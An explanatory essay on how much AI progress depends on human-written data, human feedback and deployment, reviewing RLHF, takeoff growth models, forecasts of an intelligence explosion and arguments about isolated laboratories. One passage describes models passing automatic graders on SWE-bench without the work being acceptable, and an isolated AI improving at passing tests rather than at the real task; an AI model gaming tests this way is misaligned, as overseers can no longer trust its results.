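# How far AI capability growth depends on human feedback, deployment and human-generated data

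## Where people enter the making of an AI model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which token is likely to come next. Tokens average about three quarters of an English word. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and the newest models also write software, operate computers and work through long tasks on their own. Companies train a model by running a learning algorithm over an enormous number of examples on specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the model's training compute.

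People supply much of what goes into an AI model. They wrote the books, web pages and code used in training, they demonstrate and grade work, and as customers they help pay for the chips. It now matters in practice how far AI progress depends on these contributions, because some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips and progress accelerates. If each improvement needs new human writing, new human judgement or new customers, that process has to wait for people at some point.

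GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow from start to finish. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The summaries give little detail. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gives Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, scores no better, but its documents fill some of the gaps that OpenAI leaves.

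### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In doing so, it learns grammar, facts and the patterns of code. Anthropic's *Model training notice* compares the result to "a sophisticated autocomplete".

On the EU form, OpenAI reported using more than 10 trillion tokens of text across all stages of Astra's training, the highest option on the form. It also reported using more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists sources including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own web crawler, private datasets and material from partners.

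They also include synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model instead of a person. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated it. Those models learned from human writing, so people still contribute to synthetic text indirectly. OpenAI does not divide the 10 trillion tokens by source, so outsiders cannot tell what share people wrote. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists much the same sources for Claude Opus 5, plus physical texts that the company acquired.

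### Post-training

After pretraining, a model continues text rather than following instructions. In the later stages, called post-training, demonstrations, feedback and practice tasks shape what it does.

Demonstrations usually come first. People write examples of good responses, and the model trains on them directly. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), whereas current systems often train on millions of examples, some human and some synthetic. The human examples have also become more specialised. For Astra, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real knowledge work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel points to job adverts for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic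 securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

Next come ratings. Human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs, and the standard way of using it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) and *From Tokens To Agents* describe the procedure in similar terms:

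1. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and annotators rank them.
2. Where several annotators ranked the same output, the developer merges their rankings, for example by majority rule.
3. A separate reward model trains on the rankings until it can predict which response people would prefer.
4. RL adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model.

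The reward model stands in for the annotators, so thousands of human comparisons can steer a much larger number of training attempts without a person looking at each one. People are still involved, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how the company engages crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

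The third ingredient is practice. OpenAI uses RL to train its reasoning models to work through a problem before they answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives almost no other detail about the method. Across the industry, much of this practice takes place in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces, programs or games with tasks and a way to score them. The score often comes from a verifier, an automatic check such as a unit test for code. The model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, the verifier identifies the successful attempts, and the algorithm makes those more likely.

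Patel describes this as a way of using compute to find good data. It works only if the model already has some chance of reaching a correct solution, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Patel says this is why companies still need so many expert demonstrations even when a verifier can check the answers. People also build many of the environments, often by taking real software that engineers wrote and having the model reproduce it.

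### Release, users and the next round of chips

Deployment, meaning use by people outside the team that built the model, produces a new kind of data. OpenAI may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs. It answered "no" to the form's question about interactions with Astra, which was not yet on the market. Users of older products therefore helped to shape Astra, and any lessons from Astra's own users will mostly arrive with a later model. Continual learning, in which a model lastingly improves from the work it does after release, would shorten that delay.

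Anthropic uses data from feedback buttons, and from chats and coding sessions when users have agreed. It may also use data from its own employees' work with unreleased models. A company with several thousand staff can observe a model in use without selling it to anyone, although its staff do a much narrower range of jobs than its customers.

Customers also help pay for the computing that AI models need. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show that it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, so investors had to cover the difference. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure against revenue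 of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Part of that spending goes to serving customers rather than training new models. Within a year, revenue from customers had grown enough to cover all of Anthropic's computing bill, though the company still made a small operating loss over the half-year.

### Three kinds of data shortage

"Running out of data" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), uses a division that he credits to Herbie Bradley:

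| What is short | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | More data of a kind the developer already holds | More text like Wikipedia's |
| Quality | Better examples of skills the data already shows | Expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
| Coverage | Data on skills and knowledge not yet represented | How to operate the machines in a factory |

A company can have a large quantity of data that still covers some skills poorly. There is a great deal of computer code online but much less material showing how a good researcher decides which experiment to run, and writing more code would not fill that gap. Davidson thinks limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs somewhat. Coverage matters more for jobs that leave little written trace. Finished spreadsheets are easy to find, but a record of how an analyst built one, including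 the false starts, usually doesn't exist unless someone pays for it.

Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute. It can come from better data as well as better algorithms. A company that replaces mediocre examples with expert ones may get a stronger model from the same chips, and to outsiders this looks the same as an improvement in the learning method. Researchers measure such gains by a compute multiplier, the factor by which a new method or dataset reduces the compute needed to match the old result.

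### How much more data a model needs than a person

All of these shortages would matter less if models could learn from as little data as people do. People have much higher sample efficiency, meaning they need far less data to reach a given level of skill.

Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Dividing Astra's minimum of 10 trillion by 200 million gives 50,000. At 100 trillion tokens the ratio is 500,000, and it takes 200 trillion to reach the million that Patel mentions. (This counts a word as one token. Proper conversion would lower each ratio by about a quarter, which hardly matters at this scale.)

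The human figure is reasonable. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that a person hears at most about 200 million words by age 20, or takes in 400 million if they also read a lot. For people who grow up hearing little language, the total may be as low as 30 million. Ten trillion tokens is between 25,000 and more than 300,000 times these totals.

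The cause of the gap is much less settled. Frank offers three possible explanations: evolution gives children a head start, they learn through all their senses, and much of the language they hear comes from adults who are responding to them. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relies heavily on the head start. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent well over a decade learning how objects and people move, while a neural network may start from random numbers. The essay also argues that hardware limits lead companies to train fairly small models on huge datasets, which makes the models look more wasteful of data than they have to be.

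Patel has replies to most of this. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes, so evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained model in it. Patel accepts that evolution could still have stored a very good learning procedure. Counting everything people see and hear would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and lower Astra's ratio to around 1,000 or less. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, which suggests that the extra sensory data is not the main source of human intelligence.

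Larger models do learn more from each example, so one might hope to close the gap with size alone. Patel's answer relies on the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of parameters *N* (the adjustable values inside it) and its number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. An infinitely large model would eliminate only the middle term. In a well-balanced training run the middle and last terms are of similar size, so without the middle term, the last could roughly double before the total error rose above its original level. With β at about 0.28, the last term doubles when the amount of data falls by a factor of roughly ten. That tenfold saving is useful but small next to 50,000.

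In the comments on the LessWrong essay, AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive like a person from 18 years of varied experience and 30 hours of driving. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but saw about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive from around two years of varied driving.

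For judging dependence on people, the lifetime ratio probably matters less than how much new data a pretrained model needs to learn its next skill. Patel's case is harder to explain away on this second comparison. An educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but companies still buy work from hundreds of experts for each skill they teach a pretrained model, even though it has read far more than that adult. This evidence is informal because it comes from job adverts and data suppliers' revenue, not a controlled measurement.

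A model that needs a great many examples to learn a task can still be profitable. A company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient learning can be worth the cost for common tasks. The inefficiency is a bigger problem for rare tasks and for new ones that nobody has produced examples of yet.

### Slowing progress and stopping it

The contributions along Astra's path fall under three forms of dependence. A developer may depend on human-made data, which includes demonstrations and hand-built environments as well as ordinary writing. It may depend on human feedback, meaning the judgements used in training about which outputs are better. And it may depend on deployment, which lets it observe users' behaviour and earn revenue from them. These forms can overlap. For example, a thumbs-down in ChatGPT is human feedback that OpenAI gets only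 because it has deployed a product. But a developer can also depend on one form without another, by hiring raters for a model it never releases or earning billions from business customers whose conversations it never trains on.

It also matters how much each form limits progress. Suppose three successive generations of AI would take 12, 6 and 3 months with unlimited data. If a data shortage makes each generation take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each arrives later, but progress still accelerates. Davidson expects data shortages to have roughly this effect once AI is doing the research, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

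A dependence can also set a minimum time for each step. If every generation of a model needs six months of customer use before the company can build the next one, better research cannot shorten the interval below six months. Progress then continues at a human pace but stops accelerating. Progress itself would stop only if developers lacked an input that they could not get more of, replace or learn to do without.

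## Growth models of AI takeoff and what they assume about data

Most forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it, use a growth equation from economics. Charles Jones and other economists developed it to describe how research effort improves technology. The equation has terms for researchers and for ideas getting harder to find, but none for data, users or customers. Most modellers have either included these in another quantity or left them out.

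### The shared equation

Call the level of AI software *A* and the research labour spent on improving it *L*. Doubling *A* means that the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. The equation is:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or queue for the same computers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the pace of a team of fixed size.

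While people do the research, hiring determines how fast *L* grows. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, a condition forecasters usually write as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

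If β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, then at *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last: 6 months, then 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0. At *r* = 0.6, each takes about 1.32 times as long: 6 months, then 7.9, 10.4 and 13.8. After roughly two years, software has improved 32-fold at the higher value and 8-fold at the lower one. That difference is large, but the pace of progress changes gradually as *r* passes 1. Taken literally, the accelerating series reaches infinite progress in just under four years, so some limit outside the equation has to take over first.

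Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a version with λ fixed at 1, which changes the speeds but not the threshold. It also shows that progress can be fast even in a "fizzle". If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to a year of current progress from software, hardware and spending combined. The starting speed therefore matters as well as *r*, and a data shortage could affect either.

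### What a data term would do

The simplest way to add data is to multiply in another term, *D*^δ, where *D* is the supply of useful training data and δ measures how much it matters. None of the models below has this term, but it makes their assumptions easier to compare. Take λ = 0.6, δ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, values chosen only for illustration:

| Supply of useful data | What happens to software progress |
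| --- | --- |
| AI produces it, in step with *A* | *r* is effectively (0.6 + 0.4)/0.8 = 1.25, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last |
| People produce it, and it grows 50% a year | Growth settles at 2.25 times a year |
| It stays frozen | *r* is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last |

The middle row comes from solving for a constant growth rate. Growth is constant when the drag from harder ideas cancels the help from extra AI labour and extra data, which requires *A* to grow at δ/(β − λ) times the rate of *D*. Here that ratio is 2, so when *D* grows by a factor of 1.5, *A* grows by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. In this case people determine the rate of progress even though AI does all the research.

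In this version, progress continues even if the amount of data stops growing, because more research effort can always make up for some of the missing data. Progress stops only if research cannot substitute for data at all, as when an AI system needs a fact about the world that it can't work out by reasoning. The choice of equation therefore largely determines whether the model predicts slowing or stopping, even before its parameters are estimated.

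The table also shows that an estimate of *r* from historical growth could be too high for a laboratory that later cuts itself off from new data. If researchers and data had grown at the same rate in the past, someone who counted only researchers would measure *r* as 1.25, but the laboratory's *r* would be 0.75.

### Estimates of r

When research effort and software both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought gives a rough example from computer algorithms in general. For problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by around 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, though Forethought warns against putting much weight on this estimate.

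The more careful estimates of *r* come from the research group Epoch AI. Its central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other estimates are 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems trained by RL, 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought adjusts these figures upwards because they leave out improvements made after pretraining and progress that creates new abilities rather than reducing the compute needed for old ones. Its best guess is that *r* is currently between 1 and 4.

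Epoch's researchers have also made the main argument for a lower value of *r*. AI research needs experiments, which need chips. During the years these estimates cover, developers gained more researchers and far more computing power, so some of the progress credited to the researchers came from the chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and only the contribution of labour grows. That could bring *r* below 1 even where the historical estimate is well above 1.

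The discount may be large. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, guesses that labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined returns to labour and compute. If compute and the number of researchers had grown equally fast, that would cut the image-recognition figure from 1.4 to between 0.17 and 0.49. Compute actually grew faster, so the cut would be even larger.

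Forethought has some good replies. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed chips can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can substitute for large ones. AI researchers could also turn to methods that need few experiments, such as better prompting. The disagreement is about how much a small experiment reveals about a large model. If researchers can judge some ideas only at the largest scale the chips allow, efficiency doesn't help, because a developer with fixed chips can never run more of the largest experiments. Forethought accepts part of the argument and lowers its range to roughly 0.5 to 2, which has values on both sides of the threshold.

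The same argument applies to data, but nobody has made a comparable correction for it. Forethought counts ways of getting high-quality data as software, so it attributes to AI researchers gains that came from paying experts for demonstrations. The size of this bias depends on how much past progress came from better data, which experiments can at least partly measure.

Davidson has done much of Forethought's work on this subject. When a reader raised data in a discussion of the group's 2025 modelling, he agreed that failing to think it through was one of the model's biggest weaknesses, and a weakness of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. He was unsure which way a correction would change the results. He thought AI researchers would probably find nothing as convenient as the internet to train on, but that the internet is poor training data for real-world tasks and abundant AI labour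 might produce much better material. The reader replied that this considerably limited how far the model could change their mind, which seems fair.

### Where the models put data and people

Five models or families of models account for much of the quantitative debate: Davidson's full takeoff model (2023), Epoch's GATE (2025), Forethought's estimates, METR's simpler model, and the AI Futures Model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

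| Model | Explicit inputs | Data | Users and customers | Institutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full takeoff model | Research labour, experiment compute, training compute, spending | No separate input | Useful AI attracts more spending | No separate input |
| GATE | Compute, research and labour across a whole economy | No separate input | Automated work raises output, which pays for investment | Appear mainly through investment |
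| Forethought | Research effort on fixed chips | Part of software | Absent | Policy proposals outside the equation |
| AI Futures Model | Coding labour, research taste, experiment and training compute | Improves in proportion to algorithms | Revenue helps to date one milestone | Forecasts assume no slowdown |
| METR | Human labour, compute, share of tasks automated | Part of the overall rate of software progress | Absent | Absent |

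Davidson's full takeoff model and GATE both start with the amount of effective compute that would let AI do all human work. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a developer can increase it by buying chips or improving its methods. Both models divide work into many tasks that AI takes over gradually, and both use a version of the shared equation to represent how research improves software. In both models, effective compute alone determines what AI can do, so a developer with enough of it can automate any task, even one with no training data. Both therefore leave out the gaps in coverage described in the previous section.

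Growth models of AI takeoff treat customers as a source of funding, either explicitly or implicitly. In GATE, AI that automates work increases economic output, and some of that output is invested in more chips and research, so weak demand would slow progress. In METR's model and the AI Futures Model, the growth of the leading developer's compute is instead fixed in advance. In METR's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Such a schedule assumes that customers and investors will pay for the chips, but disappointing sales wouldn't change it unless the modeller edited it.

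The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, has the most detailed account of research. It separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Its main milestones are the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. The first comes when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second comes when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

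The model also has its own version of the *r* threshold, which is crossed when better research taste alone, with no extra coding or compute, would make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. With Eli Lifland's settings at release, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median case, but doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

The model has 33 parameters by METR's count, and none of them is for data. It implicitly assumes that progress on data is proportional to progress on algorithms. This is the top row of the earlier table, in which useful data keeps pace with *A*. The assumption has been roughly safe so far, because companies have bought more human data while they improved their algorithms. It becomes a much stronger assumption after full automation, when AI research speeds up many times over but people still write expert demonstrations at the same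 speed.

METR's model has only eight parameters, so it is easier to see through. With *S* for software efficiency, *C* for compute and *f* for the share of research tasks that AI has automated, it is:

growth rate of *S* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(−β)

Kwa's model adds a compute term to the shared equation. It assumes that people work only on tasks AI cannot yet do, and that those tasks always limit the pace of the rest. Automating half the work therefore doubles the effect of human labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

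This model could represent a dependence on people through *f*, without a new variable. Suppose 5% of AI research and development consists of getting something from people outside the laboratory, such as expert judgements or records of how a business works, and AI cannot do without it. Then *f* cannot exceed 95%, and the multiplier on labour cannot exceed 20. Kwa lets *f* approach 100%, which in effect assumes that such work eventually shrinks to almost nothing.

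Kwa deliberately made several of the model's assumptions conservative. Near full automation, the multiplier on labour grows no faster than *S* to the power 0.67, and the largest value of α in METR's ranges is 0.35. Multiplying these gives 0.23, below the smallest β of 0.3, so with fixed chips and a fixed staff, progress always slows down. Research output in the model still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, because compute and staff keep growing as automation spreads. Very fast progress therefore doesn't require *r* above 1, as long as outside money keeps coming in.

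### Forecasters' adjustments for data

When the AI Futures Model came out, its median date for the Automated Coder with Lifland's settings was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid 2032. His two main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks that it leaves out. He didn't say how much of the delay came from each. He thought data could turn out to be either more or less limiting than the model assumes, and guessed that including it would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on fully.

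The best-known quantitative allowance for data in this literature is an unspecified part of about a year and a half, based on judgement, and new evidence soon outweighed it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Lifland's earlier date as early 2032 and moves it to mid 2030, after a few months of unexpectedly good coding agents. Lifland made the same allowance for data in August.

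Lifland applied this allowance to the arrival of the Automated Coder. He adjusted his forecast for the subsequent takeoff towards faster progress, mainly because AI would also automate hardware research and much of the economy. He raised the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He expected unknown limitations to slow takeoff, but thought the other considerations outweighed them. Data matters more in this forecast before automation than after it, which is a little odd because a human supply of data should fall behind most when AI research is fastest.

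Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thought data efficiency and continual learning were the two most plausible limits on current methods, but doubted that either would stop AI from speeding up AI research. He suggested that learning from a fleet of deployed agents might make up for poor data efficiency, and that frequent retraining in newly built RL environments might make up for the lack of continual learning.

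Other adjustments concern the minimum time each step takes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the model now accounts for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also worried about unknown steps that must happen in sequence, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Waiting for users or outside experts would be a step of this kind, though he didn't name either.

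Forethought thinks retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer can make its next run three times shorter and still use ten times more effective compute. Repeating this would shrink training time towards zero. This would not work for a fixed period of customer use, which better software cannot shorten.

The August update also gave customers a limited role in the AI Futures Model, by using AI companies' revenue as a gauge of how capable their AI systems are. The forecasters fitted a curve between revenue and a combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. Revenue does not fund chip purchases in the model.

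The group's forecasts now account even less for institutions. In August the group settled on forecasting what happens if AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or deliberate slowdown. This isolates the technical question, but the resulting dates are no longer predictions of when anything will actually happen.

### Current forecasts and evidence from inside Anthropic

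The forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

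METR's investigation of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

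The AI Futures Project translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. The group then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Matching a second estimate, for May, made the date later. Simple extrapolations of research taste, the share of work Anthropic has automated, and staff's reported productivity gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

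None of these methods includes data as a variable. Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever supported it will continue, including Anthropic's purchases of expert work and its access to users' sessions. The forecasts are therefore reasonable guides to a company that keeps buying and collecting data, as Anthropic presumably will through 2027, but weaker evidence about a company that stops.

METR looked for bottlenecks and, Infobae reports, saw no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available on whether data is about to hold back a leading laboratory, but it is hard to rely on because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and has no confidence in the conclusion. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential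 RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

Surveys of researchers are of limited use here because they mostly measure how much AI helps, not what limits it. The gains reported in Anthropic's staff surveys have risen steeply. In September 2025, a sample chosen from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool gave a median speed-up of 1.25 times. A survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times. By October, users of the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure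 comes from informal Slack polls, and METR considered it very weak evidence. METR's own study of coding, published in February 2026, measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought that people who expected AI to help had been less willing to take part.

The 12-fold increase in effective labour and the 1.7-fold acceleration are more consistent than they seem. The middle of METR's parameter ranges gives a labour exponent α of about 0.21, and 12^0.21 is about 1.7. Both numbers are loose, so the match may well be luck. If it isn't, a twelvefold increase in effective labour less than doubles the rate of progress, and something other than labour accounts for the rest. METR's equation attributes the rest to compute because it includes no other factor, but a shortage of good data, or a wait for people to supply it, would produce the same weak return to labour.

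## Arguments over whether a laboratory could improve AI in isolation

None of the growth models shows how far AI research could get with only what a laboratory already has, and people have mostly argued about that in essays. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research group GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that a laboratory cut off from the economy could fully automate AI research and still not produce AI that is good at most other work. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in September 2026, took the other side. He thinks data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

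Davidson and Reed partly agree. Davidson expects AI to master AI research first and then learn most other jobs from real-world data, and Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. They disagree mainly about how much outside data AI would need to learn those other jobs and how long it would take to get.

### Reed's argument

Reed first argues that models become good at what they practise. He thinks their very uneven abilities mostly reflect their training data. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which says each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes one failure in a leading model. Reed argues that companies shouldn't have to train models one skill at a time if training gave them general problem-solving ability. He admits that RL may generalise better than this implies, but he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now.

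Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues from the same observation that either models will soon learn on the job, in which case there is little point in teaching them Excel in advance, or they won't, and AI that can do most human work is not close. The companies' behaviour is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because a company can sell a model that knows Excel today and spend the money on research. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, for all users. His stronger argument is that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace, such as what a certain type of cell looks like on one laboratory's slides.

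Reed next claims that most work leaves no usable record. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a start-up but almost no step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed compares training on other subjects to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most kinds of work are in that position now.

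Reed argues that no gain in sample efficiency would help where the relevant data does not exist. That is true, but there is nearly always some data to obtain. In a footnote, he accepts that a laboratory could build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras, but he replies that this would be slow and expensive and would still tie progress to the real economy. Filming workers does depend on human-made data, but it doesn't require a deployed product, so this part of the argument does not show that a laboratory needs customers.

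### Simulated practice and market knowledge

A laboratory could generate its own practice material if it could tell good work from bad. Reed doubts that it could do so in isolation. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated AI might keep getting better at passing such tests without getting better at the work they are meant to measure. Reed's essay takes its title from this problem, known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

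Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic's tests hadn't caught that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in old records but was useless for an early warning.

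Practice can be difficult even when success is easy to check. In RL, thousands of attempts have to start from identical copies of a task. It is easy to copy a software project, but a thousand AI agents can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel thinks this helps explain why models have learned to operate computers much more slowly than to code. Developers can build imitation websites, but this currently takes a lot of labour, mostly programming, so the obstacle should shrink as coding models improve.

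Reed's more speculative premise is that some facts come into existence only when people make choices in a market. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. For example, nobody can look up how many people will buy a new product at a given price, because those people haven't decided yet. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate this information.

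Human founders don't have it either. They launch something, see who buys it and adjust. So Hayek's point shows that an AI running a business would need to try things out, but not that it would need long practice in business to do that well. Reed replies that a laboratory needs real problems to develop an AI's ability to learn from experience. He argues that without a realistic and varied set of them, automated researchers couldn't tell which of two methods for continual learning was better. He quotes Herbie Bradley, who rejects the idea of an AI laboratory as "a black box separate from the world". Bradley also suggests that deploying AI changes which tasks are left to automate. If so, some of the data a laboratory collected beforehand would be out of date by the time it was needed.

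### Deployment as a source of progress

Deployment could also speed up progress. Patel (2025) described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of one AI do different jobs across the economy, learn from them as people do and pool what they learn. The combined system would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought it might become superintelligent quite quickly, even without further improvements in algorithms. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

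Six months later, Patel expected the returns from this kind of learning to diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, and the next thousand less. He doubted the millionth would see much that the others had missed. This weakens the case that a laboratory must wait for its AI to be deployed across the whole economy. It may need real placements in each occupation, but perhaps only thousands.

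Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slower process. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people's decisions to use those products), and see limits on the speed of each:

- Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they did with neural networks for decades. New methods also have to wait for affordable hardware.
- Developers of products learn from use, and they can't expand trials quickly where mistakes are costly. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so some of this learning has to happen separately in each sector or even each firm.
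- People and organisations need time to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes this to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one has been widely deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is more modest. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that AI's benefits and risks arise from its deployment, and that this would be true even if AI improved itself. Someone can accept that and still think a laboratory could produce extremely capable AI on its own. Only some of the limits, mainly the need to learn from use and the unwritten knowledge inside firms, bear on whether it could.

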